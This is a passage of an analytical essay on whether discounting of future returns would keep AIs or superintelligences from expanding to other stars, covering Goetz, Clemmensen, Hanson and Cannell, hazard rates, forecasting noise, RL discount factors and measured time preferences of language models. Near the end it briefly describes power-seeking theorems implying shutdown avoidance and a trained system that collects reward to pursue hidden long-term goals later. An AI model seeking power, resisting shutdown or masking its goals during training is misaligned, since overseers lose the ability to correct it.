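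The remaining doubt was about physics, where Carl Shulman suggested that some loophole might allow exponential expansion, for instance into new universes. If value could grow forever at a rate above the discount rate, the discounted total would be infinite, so even a 1% chance of such growth would make the expected total infinite. Shulman's suggestion therefore rules out the claim that discounting always makes the far future negligible, but an agent that acted on it would be basing all its decisions on a very speculative possibility.

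One commenter remarked that Goetz's conclusion would explain the Fermi paradox. That explanation requires discounters to stay at home, though, which doesn't follow even if all of Goetz's assumptions are true.

### A small share of the total can still pay

Goetz claims that the far future adds little to the discounted total and that launching probes isn't worth the trouble. The first claim is true for his agent, but the second doesn't follow from it. A launch is worthwhile if its returns are worth more than the resources it uses, however small a share of the total those returns are.

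A commenter nearly raised this objection by asking whether an agent with the same values would get more of what it wanted if it expanded anyway. Goetz correctly answered that expanding means giving up something else, but he never calculated how much. The launch energy used for the break-even rates, 5.5 × 10^18 joules, is what the agent's home star produces in about 14 billionths of a second.

The rest of this comparison and the treatment of hops below are this report's own calculations. At Goetz's discount rate, all the future output of one star is worth 14.4 years of its output received now. The expansion in his model is worth 720,667 years of one star's output, or about 50,000 times as much as staying at home.

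Stars are much sparser near the Sun than at the centre of the galaxy. *interstellar trade is possible* (2017), a post on a hobbyist's blog, counts 36 stars within 12 light-years of the Sun. If that density continued outward and every star were as useful as the Sun, direct launches at nearly the speed of light would still make expansion worth about 375 times as much as the Sun alone. Allowing 40 years for construction at each star would reduce this to about 23 times.

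At Goetz's discount rate, the returns from a single distant star can add practically nothing to the total and still justify a launch. If they begin after 500 years, they are worth less than a quadrillionth as much as the home star's output, but 28 times the cost of the launch. His agent should therefore send probes whenever the payoff lag is less than about 550 years.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Tarsney describes a model with similar mathematics. Tarsney asks whether improving the distant future can be better than helping people soon. In one version of the model, humanity settles the stars and value grows as the cube of time, while a constant yearly risk gradually reduces the effect of anything done today. He then compares a long-term project with a near-term one. Goetz needed a similar comparison between a probe and the best alternative use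 of its energy.

His point about extinction is stronger. At his discount rate, an event 1,000 years away has a weight of about 8 × 10^−31, so his agent would sacrifice almost nothing to prevent everyone from dying then. Such an agent could still have good reason to launch a probe this year.

### Expansion by hops

The 550-year limit applies to probes sent from home. A colony can launch its own probes and may be much closer to the next star. Each journey from a settled star to a new one is called a hop.

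An AI with a discount rate of 0.5 a year would be far more impatient than Goetz's, halving the weight it gives a return for every 1.4 years of delay. With the same launch energy and a Sun-like star's output as the return, it would accept a lag of up to about 72 years. If it values what happens at other stars for its own sake and doesn't need anything sent home, the lag includes only travel and construction. It could reach a star 10 light-years away in about 10 years at nearly the speed of light and build its collectors in another 40. After that 50-year lag, the discounted returns would be worth about 60,000 times the launch energy.

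Fifty years later the colony has a star's output, the same discount rate and new stars within reach. It faces the same decision as the first AI, so it launches too. The original AI would approve of this second launch, which uses resources in year 50 and yields returns from year 100. Both are 50 years further away than they were for the first launch, so discounting shrinks them by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If one hop is worthwhile at a given discount rate, the next is too, and the colonies can go on to fill the galaxy.

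The expansion happens even if nobody involved cares about the galaxy. If the first colony settled 36 more stars after another 50 years, those stars would add only about one part in two billion to the present value of the original mission. Practically all of the mission's value to the AI that launched it comes from the first star, so Goetz is right that such an AI gives the distant expansion almost no weight.

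*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the speed of the frontier as the length of a hop divided by the time it takes, including the time needed to prepare the next probe. Hops of 10 light-years every 50 years would move the frontier at a fifth of the speed of light. At that speed it would cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, like the one in Goetz's model, in about 500,000 years, which is short compared with the age of the Milky Way.

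The chain can continue only if the next star is always within range. With 40 years of construction, the AI in this example has 32 years left for travel, and hundreds of stars would normally be in range. But if its probes flew at only a tenth of the speed of light, they could cover just 3.2 light-years, which is not enough to reach even Proxima, so the AI would never leave home. Cutting construction to 20 years would extend the range to 5.2 light-years, enough for Proxima but not for Barnard's Star at 5.9. Colonies could then get stuck at gaps between stars, at least for a while. Stars drift relative to one another, and in the model of *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* this motion can carry settlements outward faster than the probes do.

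The argument also assumes exponential discounting. Colonies that cared only about events before a fixed date would stop launching as that date approached.

### Returns that must reach the original home

The result changes if value counts only when it reaches the original home and home supplies the resources for every launch. The AI must then wait for the probe to travel out and for the signal to come back. At a discount rate of 0.5, the 72-year limit restricts probes to stars within 36 light-years, even if they travel at nearly the speed of light and construction takes no time. At the local density of stars, a sphere of that radius contains about 1,000 stars. If construction took 40 years, the radius would shrink to 16 light-years and the sphere would contain about 85 stars. The AI would have no reason to send a probe any further, so it would reach only a tiny fraction of the hundred billion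 or more stars in the galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes directly to other galaxies would be hopeless for such an AI, because the AI would have to wait at least five million years for the first signal from Andromeda.

However, the radius is less certain if the colonies use their own resources for further launches. For example, a colony that works only for the original AI might be 16 light-years from home, so anything it sends back takes 16 years to arrive. If it spends some energy on a probe to a star another 10 light-years out, the original AI gives up a little of what would have arrived after 16 years. It receives the new star's returns after 76 years, made up of 10 for travel, 40 for construction and 26 for the signal home. The extra wait is only 60 years, so the launch is worthwhile.

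Each further hop passes the same test, as long as it is no longer than 16 light-years and home can still use what the new colony sends. A home AI with these values would therefore want its colonies to keep expanding, although it would refuse to fund the same distant missions itself. Expansion would stay within the radius only if the home AI stopped the colonies from launching, or if further discoveries from them were worth nothing to it.

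## Growth at home and faster minds

Returns of 3% to 10% a year would not keep an AI from the nearest stars, but an AI's economy might grow much faster than that, and the AI might think much faster than a person. Dan Clemmensen combined these two ideas in a discussion on the Extropians mailing list in September 1996, and Hanson (1996) quotes his proposal in full in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. Clemmensen imagined a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that takes over its star system and wants as much computing speed and capacity as it can get, at least until some breakthrough gives it another goal. He thought it might well choose not to send mass to another star, because it could turn that mass into computers at home, and because it computes so quickly that the mission's return would lie "an incredibly large number of computational cycles into the future".

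The proposal contains two separate reasons for staying home. One is that the probe's mass could be put to other uses. The other is subjective time, measured by how much thinking a mind does rather than by a clock. Fifty years might seem impossibly long to an AI that does millions of years' worth of thinking in that period.

Faster hardware doesn't change the opportunity cost of launching a probe relative to the return. If each kilogram of hardware runs a million times faster, the AI gives up a million times as much computing at launch, but it also gains a million times as much from each kilogram at the other star. Speed affects the comparison only if the AI discounts future returns per computing cycle rather than per unit of time.

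### What the probe's mass could do at home

Clemmensen said that a probe could contribute only mass or information. He assumed that a superintelligence could use the probe's mass to compute the information locally, long before that information could arrive from another star.

Hanson called this a remarkable claim. He pointed out that a computer can't work out everything if it lacks the right inputs, and that nobody had shown a limit to how much computing a short answer might need. In the same discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996) gave the point about inputs little weight because he saw no obvious reason for a superintelligence to care about the detailed structure of distant regions.

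The amount of computing seems the bigger problem for Clemmensen, because a colony can both observe and calculate. Suppose a 5 kg probe founds a colony that ends up with as much hardware as the AI could make from the planet Mercury. If the 5 kg were used as hardware at home for 50 years, it would do as much computing as the colony does in about 24 quadrillionths of a second.

Bostrom asked when the AI would be right to keep the mass. (The list's archive dates his post to 4 January 1980, but Clemmensen answered it on 25 September 1996 and Hanson two days later.) He treated the AI's mass or available energy as its capital, and considered how much valuable computing each amount of capital would allow. Keeping the mass wouldn't be justified just because extra capital lost most of its value above some threshold. Superintelligences would start with different amounts, and those below the threshold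 would launch missions to reach it. Since each mission brings in a whole planet or star system, most would overshoot. They would then have spare capital and would lose little by spending it on more missions.

The value of extra capital would instead have to fall steeply at every level of capital, so that a small loss always did great harm and a small gain always added almost nothing. The fall would have to be extremely steep, because the gains might arrive after a thousand years and then last for billions.

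Suppose a 5 kg probe brings in a second star system after 1,000 years, and the AI that sent it uses that system for a billion years and doesn't discount at all. Suppose also that computing power approaches a ceiling as capital grows. For the mission to do no better than break even, every extra quarter of a kilogram would have to halve the remaining gap to the ceiling. Giving up 5 kg would then widen the gap about a millionfold for a thousand years, which would cancel out the benefit of closing it for a billion. An AI made from Mercury would contain about 10^24 quarter-kilograms, so on this assumption it would already be so close to the ceiling that neither the probe nor the new star would make a noticeable difference, and it would have no strong reason to refuse the mission.

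Real computing is unlikely to behave like this. An AI with many independent problems can solve twice as many with twice the hardware, and Bostrom thought that any considerable amount of such parallel work would defeat Clemmensen's argument.

Clemmensen also suggested that the discount rate might change abruptly once the superintelligence was using every resource in its system. It probably would, but opportunity cost should fall at that point, because the AI would have nowhere left to invest at home.

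### Doubling at home

A growing economy makes a stronger case for staying. Cannell (2011), in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AIs would grow by making their hardware smaller and more efficient. He models this growth on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A population of AIs could double every few years, or much faster with better manufacturing, whereas colonizing another star might take hundreds of years to double it once. Even an AI that wanted only to copy itself would do better at home. Cannell points out that nobody has colonized Antarctica, which is far cheaper to reach than Mars, let alone another star. He concludes that interstellar travel makes sense only if growth like Moore's Law ends completely.

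Several readers replied that it would end fairly soon. For example, humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26, so energy use would match the Sun's output after about 44 doublings. The table shows how long that would take.

| Time to double | Growth rate per year | Time to reach the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 830% | Under 4 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 44 years |
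| 2 years | 35% | 88 years |
| 23 years | 3% | About 1,000 years |

Yearly doubling would therefore delay expansion by decades. Faster growth makes a probe look like a worse investment, but it also uses up the better investments sooner. An AI whose economy doubled every month would have strong reasons not to launch anything this year, but those reasons would be gone within five years.

The AI might launch a mission before growth ends. Yearly doubling is a growth rate of 69%, slightly below the 71% at which a mission with a 50-year lag breaks even. If the AI already had a 5 kg probe and a launcher for it, it could justify the mission while growth continued. Cannell had much more expensive ships in mind, and he may be right about them early in the growth.

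An AI can also get more computing from each joule of energy, but this growth also has limits. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, proportional to the temperature. The formula for this limit in *Galactic gradients, postbiological evolution and the apparent failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2006) gives about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space, it gives about 110 times as many. Suppose the AI's first computers fall short of the room-temperature limit by a factor of a trillion. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings, and cooling the computers would provide another seven. Together with the growth in energy, this would allow computing to double every year for about 91 years.

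Cannell replied that a reversible computer, one that never erases anything, has no such minimum, so it could in principle do any amount of computation on a couple of watts. This is true under known physics, but a reader noted that a computer that keeps taking in new information must either overwrite something, which uses energy, or keep adding memory. Adding memory requires more matter, which is plentiful around other stars.

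He also thought that growth might continue through undiscovered physics, such as the creation of new universes. He saw support for this in the history of the cosmos, from the first particles to modern technology, because important changes on Earth seem to come ever closer together. His readers were not persuaded, because growth that will eventually level off can look exactly like exponential growth in its early stages, so the past record can't show which kind is under way. New physics might also make colonies more valuable, for example if larger black holes made better computers. And some steps in progress are usually harder than others. A civilization would spend most of its time stuck at the hard ones, where the resources of another star could help.

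Cannell treated the empty sky as further evidence that advanced civilizations turn inwards. Aliens either exist or don't, and advanced civilizations either expand or turn inwards. Observation rules out expanding aliens, so turning inwards becomes more likely. The reasoning is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how likely one thought it was that aliens exist. If all four combinations were equally likely at first, the probability of turning inwards rises from 50% to 67%. If the chance of aliens was only 1%, it rises from 50% to about 50.3%.

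One of his practical objections was that a ship might reach Alpha Centauri and find it occupied. A reader observed that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if expansion is a poor investment for everyone, nobody should have settled it first.

### Discounting by thinking time

An AI that thinks s times as fast as a person experiences s subjective years per clock year. If it discounts at 3% per subjective year, its discount rate is 0.03s per clock year. At a speed-up of about 90, this reaches 2.6 per clock year, the break-even rate for a 13-year lag. A faster AI would refuse a mission travelling to the nearest stars at almost the speed of light.

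The next table uses the same launch energy as before and assumes that the mission returns the whole output of a Sun-like star.

| Speed of thought (human = 1) | Discount rate per clock year | Longest acceptable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1,300 years |
| 10 | 0.3 | 120 years |
| 100 | 3 | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1 year |
| 1 million | 30,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 19 seconds |

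Cannell considered the last two speeds realistic for minds that run on electronic circuits, which switch far faster than neurons. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year passes in about thirty seconds.

Discount rates this high would prevent much more than interstellar travel. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury. An AI with a millionfold speed-up would give so little weight to anything beyond the next day that it would never start, and it wouldn't build a chip factory either. It would also be far too impatient to fill its own star system with computers, as Clemmensen's superintelligence does before it stops. If thinking-time discounting explains why we see no signs of alien civilizations, most AIs should have left their home systems almost untouched as well.

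It isn't obvious why an AI would discount by thinking time. Clemmensen proposed that a superintelligence might convert its mass into a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star, and think several orders of magnitude faster, so that any return from outside the system would be too far in the future to be useful. Hanson replied that Clemmensen seemed to assume a natural discount rate set by the computer hardware, and that he saw no reason for one. The next day he added that a proof of a universal minimum discount rate for computers would be well worth publishing, but that Clemmensen was a long way from having one. Human behaviour can't show whether discounting follows time lived or time spent thinking, because people all think at about the same speed. A person who discounts at 3% per year of life also discounts at 3% per year of thought.

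A reader of Cannell's post suggested that an AI's discounting would depend on how long it expected to last and how far ahead it could make useful predictions. An AI that expects to survive for 10,000 clock years faces a hazard rate of about 0.01% per clock year, whatever its speed. If it thinks a million times faster than a person, it expects to live for ten billion subjective years. Another reader similarly said that a life a million times longer should make up for the impatience.

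Speed would matter if the danger came from thinking. Suppose each subjective year carried a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would change its goals and abandon the project. A millionfold speed-up would raise the hazard rate to 1 per clock year, which would rule out a mission with a 50-year lag but not one with a 13-year lag. A very fast AI may also have little idea what its own society will want a clock year from now, even if it can predict a nearby star's output for millions of years.

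Cannell tended to agree that lifetime and planning horizon would set the discount rate, although he found it hard to show why they always should. He also said that his case against expansion was about economics and had never depended on patience. Growth at home would also seem slower to a fast mind, by the same factor. An AI sped up a billionfold would wait almost a million subjective years for a new generation of hardware, even if engineers could produce it in eight hours. Thinking speed therefore doesn't favor investing at home over investing in space.

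*The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a related dispute about whether a faster mind gets more wellbeing from the same amount of clock time. If it does, each year of starlight is worth more to a fast mind, but this is equally true of light from its home star and from any other star, so it is no reason to discount the later light more steeply.

Some goals give an AI no reason for this kind of impatience. Several of Cannell's readers brought up the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The wait doesn't change the number of paperclips, however long it seems to the AI.

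An AI that did mind the wait could also slow down. One reader remarked that an electronic mind could reduce its speed until the trip to Alpha Centauri seemed acceptably short. Another said that if he got bored watching a bullet cross the room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

This option weakens the argument more than it might seem, because discounting only by thinking time makes a fast mind impatient only while it is running. An AI that discounts this way could launch a probe, switch itself off, and wake when the returns begin 50 years later. It would have done no thinking in between, so the returns would keep their full weight. Its home star would have aged 50 years out of roughly 10 billion, and if the AI's machines had stored energy in the meantime, it would wake with more energy than it had before. By its own values, it should stay off for as long as waiting keeps bringing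 in more stars.

An AI would be exposed to accidents and rivals while it slept, though it could leave a simpler program on guard. If it still thought the danger too great, it would stay awake because of the hazard rate, which is measured in clock time.

### Minds that stay small

Faster thinking also makes communication delays subjectively longer, whatever the discount rate. At a millionfold speed-up, light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, and a message that takes 0.2 seconds to cross the world takes more than two subjective days. At a billionfold speed-up, light covers only 30 centimetres. (Cannell gives 300 centimetres, which is ten times too much.) A mind whose parts must exchange information quickly therefore has to be small, which is one attraction of Clemmensen's neutron star. Light crosses an object 20 kilometres wide in about 70 millionths of a second, but takes nearly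 17 minutes to cross a Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit.

However, there can be many minds even if the size of each one is limited. A colony can think for itself without being part of the AI that launched it. One of Cannell's readers said he would be happy to create new worlds of like-minded people even with a long communication delay. Another expected distant minds to write longer letters, as people did when the post was slow.

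Ćirković and Bradbury make communication delay part of a broader case for compact civilizations. They assume that advanced civilizations will want to process information as efficiently as possible. Because computing takes less energy at low temperatures, they expect such civilizations to migrate to the cold outer regions of the galaxy, where astronomers have done little searching for alien signals. These civilizations would resemble city-states more than empires. In a footnote, they suggest that once a civilization is complex enough, it becomes very hard to move an intelligent part of it so far away that light delay matters, though the simplest interstellar drones might be an exception. A self-copying probe that builds solar collectors and follows fixed instructions might well be simple enough.

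Ćirković and Bradbury's hypothesis can't rest on impatience, because the migration itself would be very slow. The edge of the galaxy is more than 30,000 light-years from the Sun, a journey of over 300,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. The rewards are also modest. In the outermost regions, by their estimate, the computing available per joule rises with the square root of the distance from the galactic centre, so a civilization would have to double its distance to get 41% more computing from the same energy. Capturing a second star like its first would give it 100% more computing, usually after a much shorter trip. They call their assumption that all advanced civilizations maximize computing efficiency the most controversial of their eight. Even if it is correct, an efficient civilization could still want more energy.

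John Smart's transcension hypothesis goes further, suggesting that advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into "inner space" rather than out among the stars. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart describes inner space as ever smaller and denser domains with richer simulations and experiences. At the physical limit, these domains would resemble black holes. He mentions speculation by a few astrophysicists that civilizations inside them might be able to connect "instantly", which would remove the communication delay. This part of the hypothesis has very little support. If black holes turn out to be the best computers, a civilization might also want the mass of other stars to make a bigger one.

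Smart expects almost all civilizations to transcend. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes the abstract of his 2012 paper, which compares transcension to the development of an organism. Civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which are very rare late in a life cycle. Young civilizations might produce brief broadcasts or a little subtle engineering in a few galaxies before they disappeared inwards.

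But the comparison with organisms doesn't show that civilizations develop as predictably. An embryo develops predictably because natural selection has acted on an immense number of earlier embryos, and civilizations would need a similar process. And if a galaxy produced a million civilizations and only one in 10,000 failed to transcend, a hundred could still expand.

Hanson had raised the same difficulty with Clemmensen, who supposed that each star system might contain a single superintelligence and that all of them might conclude that star travel was uneconomical. Hanson answered that whether something is economical depends on the decider's preferences, so Clemmensen needed a process that would give all the superintelligences nearly the same preferences. Hanson named only one such process, evolutionary selection, which he expected to favour patience. Two days later he wrote that without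 pressure to conform, one should expect motives to vary across the visible universe.

Clemmensen eventually said he didn't believe superintelligences would behave as he had described, because humans wouldn't be able to understand their motives. He had offered the "computational discount rate" only as an example of his more general suggestion that something about being a superintelligence might lead all of them to choose not to explore.

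In his last reply, Hanson argued that even if only one star system in ten cared about seeing the distant universe up close, something else would still have to lower the odds of visible expansion by a factor of 10^20.

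## Where an AI's discount rate could come from

An AI would need a discount rate above 71% a year to refuse a mission with a 50-year lag, and above 260% to refuse one whose returns arrive after 13 years. Hanson objected that Clemmensen's proposal named no process that would make superintelligences so impatient. Danger, poor forecasting and uncertainty about the right rate can all make an AI discount the future, but they would rarely produce rates this high. Training could produce them if AI systems adopted the discounting used in training as part of their own goals.

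### Danger

A constant hazard rate leads to exponential discounting, just as impatience does. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive the same result for people with no other reason to discount. A selfish person's discount rate is then the yearly risk of dying plus the yearly risk of human extinction, since either would prevent any later enjoyment.

For danger alone to produce a discount rate of 71% a year, an AI would have to expect to survive for only about 17 months on average. Its chance of lasting 50 years would be less than one in a quadrillion. It would be unlikely to finish building collectors around its own star, so civilizations in this much danger would leave the sky empty even if they were perfectly patient. A lower rate would rule out a mission with a 1,000-year lag, but danger alone would produce that rate only if the AI expected to survive for about 26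 years on average.

If the returns must reach home, the AI has to discount them for the risk that it is destroyed, that its property is seized, or that the colony stops sending anything. If it only wants the other star put to use, it still has to discount for the risk of war or seizure at that star, but danger at home may be a reason to launch the mission.

An AI could also make up for some losses by founding new colonies. Growiec and Prettner show that a family that cares about its descendants has a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the extinction rate minus the birth rate, so if births replace deaths, only the risk of extinction is left. If disasters destroyed 1% of an AI's colonies each year and the others replaced them at the same rate, its total holdings would stay constant. It would then discount only for dangers that could destroy all the colonies together, such as a design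 fault in every copy or a hostile civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light.

Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. This effect would be a weaker deterrent for an AI considering whether to settle a nearby star. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, the AI would have a 37% chance of surviving the 50 years until a colony was ready, and after that a disaster at home would not destroy everything.

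### Poor forecasts

An AI might care equally about every date and still act impatiently because it can't predict the distant future well. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models such an agent. The agent combines a prior, which is what it knows about the usual value of events of some kind, with an unbiased but noisy estimate of the value of one particular event. The noisier the estimate, the more the agent relies on the prior.

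If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the weight on the estimate after t years is

1/(1+αt).

Here α is the variance that each year of delay adds to the noise, divided by the variance in the true values of such events. When the prior average is zero, the agent acts on average like a hyperbolic discounter. With an α of 0.1 a year, it would value a 100-unit benefit at 50 units if it was 10 years away and at about 9 units if it was 100 years away.

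Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment on monkeys that supports this explanation. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second. In a computer foraging task with the same timing, they showed very little discounting. Their patience was presumably the same in both, so they probably understood the foraging task better.

Forecasting noise would have to be extreme to stop an AI from expanding to other stars. The discount rate it produces at a delay of t years is α/(1+αt), which is always less than 1/t. At 50 years, the rate is therefore below 2% a year, however bad the forecasts are. A single year of a star's output, arriving after 50 years, would be worth less than the launch only if α were above 4 × 10^13. Errors in forecasts one year ahead would then be almost seven million times as large as the usual differences in value between projects.

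The prior matters too, because noise pulls the estimate towards the prior average, which need not be zero. Gabaix and Laibson give an example with a prior average of 1 and an α of 0.1. After 10 periods, an event worth 3 seems worth 2 on average, and one worth −1 seems worth 0. Poor foresight can therefore make a distant disaster look better than it is and a distant benefit look worse.

An AI might have learned from experience that distant projects usually fail and never return more than a few times the resources invested in them. It could then dismiss a forecast return of a quadrillion times the investment as an error. But it would be distrusting the size of the return more than the delay, and if it had already built collectors around its own star, it would have good evidence that a return that large was realistic.

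In the model, agents discount less when they are more intelligent, have more relevant experience or spend longer thinking. An AI that could build an interstellar probe would probably have all three advantages. If it still found its forecasts too unreliable, it could build a better telescope or send a small scout first.

### Uncertainty about the rate

An AI may not know which discount rate it should use, for instance because it is unsure how dangerous the galaxy is. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an agent in this position should average the weights that the possible rates assign to a benefit, which produces a very different result from averaging the rates themselves. As the delay grows, the higher rates contribute almost nothing to the average weight, so the lowest possible rate determines how the agent values the far future.

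Suppose an AI thinks the correct discount rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% a year. A benefit 1,000 years away has a weight of 0.905 at the first rate and about 4 × 10^−44 at the second. The average weight is 0.45, equivalent to a constant rate of about 0.08%. If the AI averaged the rates instead, it would use 5% and get a weight of about 2 × 10^−22.

| Delay (years) | Average weight | Constant rate that gives the same weight |
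|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.70% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.079% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.017% |

In this example, the possibility of a high rate acts as a one-time risk that lowers the value of a distant return by about half, however long the delay. Even if the AI gave the 0.01% rate only a one-in-a-million chance, a mission with a 1,000-year delay would be worth about 20 trillion times the launch energy.

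This reasoning works well for hazards, because the overall chance of surviving 1,000 years is the average of the chances in a safe galaxy and a dangerous one. It is less secure for uncertain investment returns. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that comparing expected future values can make the highest rate dominate. If the launch energy had an even chance of growing at 10% a year at home, the expected amount after 1,000 years would be about 10^43 times the original, far more than the other star could ever supply. But a home economy would run out of starlight long before then, so the 10% rate couldn't last.

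### A mind with several discount rates

The same mathematics applies when one person's preferences are in effect a weighted average of many different preferences, as if parts of the person wanted different things. Hanson noted this possibility in his reply to Clemmensen. A single superintelligence in control of a star system might have preferences of this kind.

An AI made up of parts with different discount rates could launch a probe even if only a very small part of it is patient. Suppose one part discounts at 1% a year and all the others are far too impatient to care about a return 1,000 years away. If the AI adds up its parts' valuations in proportion to their weights, the mission breaks even when the patient part has one ten-trillionth of the total weight.

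The result depends on how the parts make decisions. In a majority vote, the patient part would always lose. If each part controlled its own share of the energy, the patient part could launch the probe without persuading the others. One ten-trillionth of the Sun's output is about 38 terawatts, which would supply the launch energy in less than two days.

### Discounting in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely. Developers usually include a discount factor, γ, and multiply a reward's value by it once for each step of delay. With a γ of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 0.99 of an immediate one, a reward 100 steps away for 0.37, and a reward 1,000 steps away for 0.00004. A reward of one unit per step forever is worth 100 units now, so people often say such a system has a horizon of 100 steps.

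The equivalent yearly rate depends on how long a step lasts. The table is for a hypothetical AI that applies a γ of 0.99 to its own plans, with the usual launch energy and the output of a Sun-like star.

| Length of a step | Discount rate per year | Longest acceptable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 320,000 | 38 minutes |
| 1 hour | 88 | 4 months |
| 1 day | 3.7 | 9 years |
| 1 week | 0.52 | 69 years |
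| 1 year | 0.01 | 4,000 years |

If each step is shorter than about five days, the discount rate is high enough to rule out a mission with a 50-year lag. A typical training setup could therefore produce more than enough impatience to rule out such a mission, if the trained system adopted the discount factor as part of its goals.

There is no strong reason to expect a trained AI to adopt the discount factor used in its training as its own discount rate. The training method uses this factor to set how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Developers often choose its value to make learning more stable, and they may have no view about how much the system should care about next year. The system can learn behaviour that scores well without representing the factor anywhere.

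Training makes a system less likely to give up reward now for something that will happen long after the rewards have stopped counting, because doing so lowers its score. But a system with long-term goals might have no opportunity to make such a sacrifice during training, or might collect the reward as the best way to pursue its goals later. It would then score the same as a system whose goals covered only the next 100 steps, even though only the system with long-term goals would have a reason to launch a probe after training.

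The discount factor also affects a well-known argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the optimal actions for most of the rewards an agent could have are those that keep more options open. Some of their theorems hold at any discount factor, but require one set of options to contain a copy of the other. Their results about where agents end up in the long run, including the tendency to avoid being shut down, require a factor of 1 or close to it.

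Reaching another star is an option that becomes valuable only after a long delay, so these theorems give little reason to expect an agent that discounts the future steeply to seek it. They also assume agents that already maximize a given reward, so they can't show whether training would produce an agent that discounts steeply.

### What language models choose

Several research teams have tried to measure the time preferences of language models by giving them hypothetical choices between sums of money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted curves to the results. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted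 the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. They concluded that larger models put considerable weight on the future, though they excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis.

*EconEvals* (2025), with data that run to January 2026, reports different results. It prompted 16 models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The choices implied yearly interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the rates for four of the models at each delay.

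| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Only Gemini's rates in this table fall clearly with delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. The fall could have another cause, because one of Gemini's explanations for taking $100 now was that an extra $5 wasn't worth the trouble of waiting a month. The other three models chose roughly as an exponential discounter would. An AI that really discounted at the overall rates in *EconEvals* would accept lags of about 330 to 1,000 years.

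Studies also disagree about whether models are more patient than people. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used delays of one month to 50 years and found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than humans. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that small Qwen3 models discounted three to eight times less steeply than the human comparison group. They used the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices such as $80 today or $85 in 157 days (*Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, 2025).

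*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested, including some trained to reason before answering. Their fitted probability of waiting didn't consistently rise with a larger reward and fall with a longer delay.

An AI as impatient as humans could still choose interstellar expansion. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average human discount rate was about 33% a year. At that rate, an AI would accept a lag of up to 110 years before seeing returns.

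Some of the answers may imitate human ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve older models six questions about risk and time preferences. Larger and newer models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, while its predecessor Claude 2 did so for only one. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model attributed its impatient answer to "a model of common human decision-making" and denied having preferences of its own. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

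The preferences are also easy to change. When *EconEvals* added an interest rate to the prompt, the 15 models it tested this way made choices consistent with that rate at least 94% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a Qwen3 model's preferences by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it ran. This multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

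The same Qwen3 model often failed to connect delays with deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option would pay in time, but the model chose the second about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Some leading models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

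Even perfectly consistent answers about delays of up to five years would reveal very little about how an AI values the returns from interstellar missions. Suppose one AI discounts exponentially at 5% a year and another uses the hyperbola 1/(1+0.057t), where t is the delay in years. Their weights for a benefit never differ by more than one percentage point over the first five years, so a questionnaire about money would barely distinguish them. At 1,000 years, the hyperbolic AI gives the benefit about 10^20 times as much weight as the exponential one.

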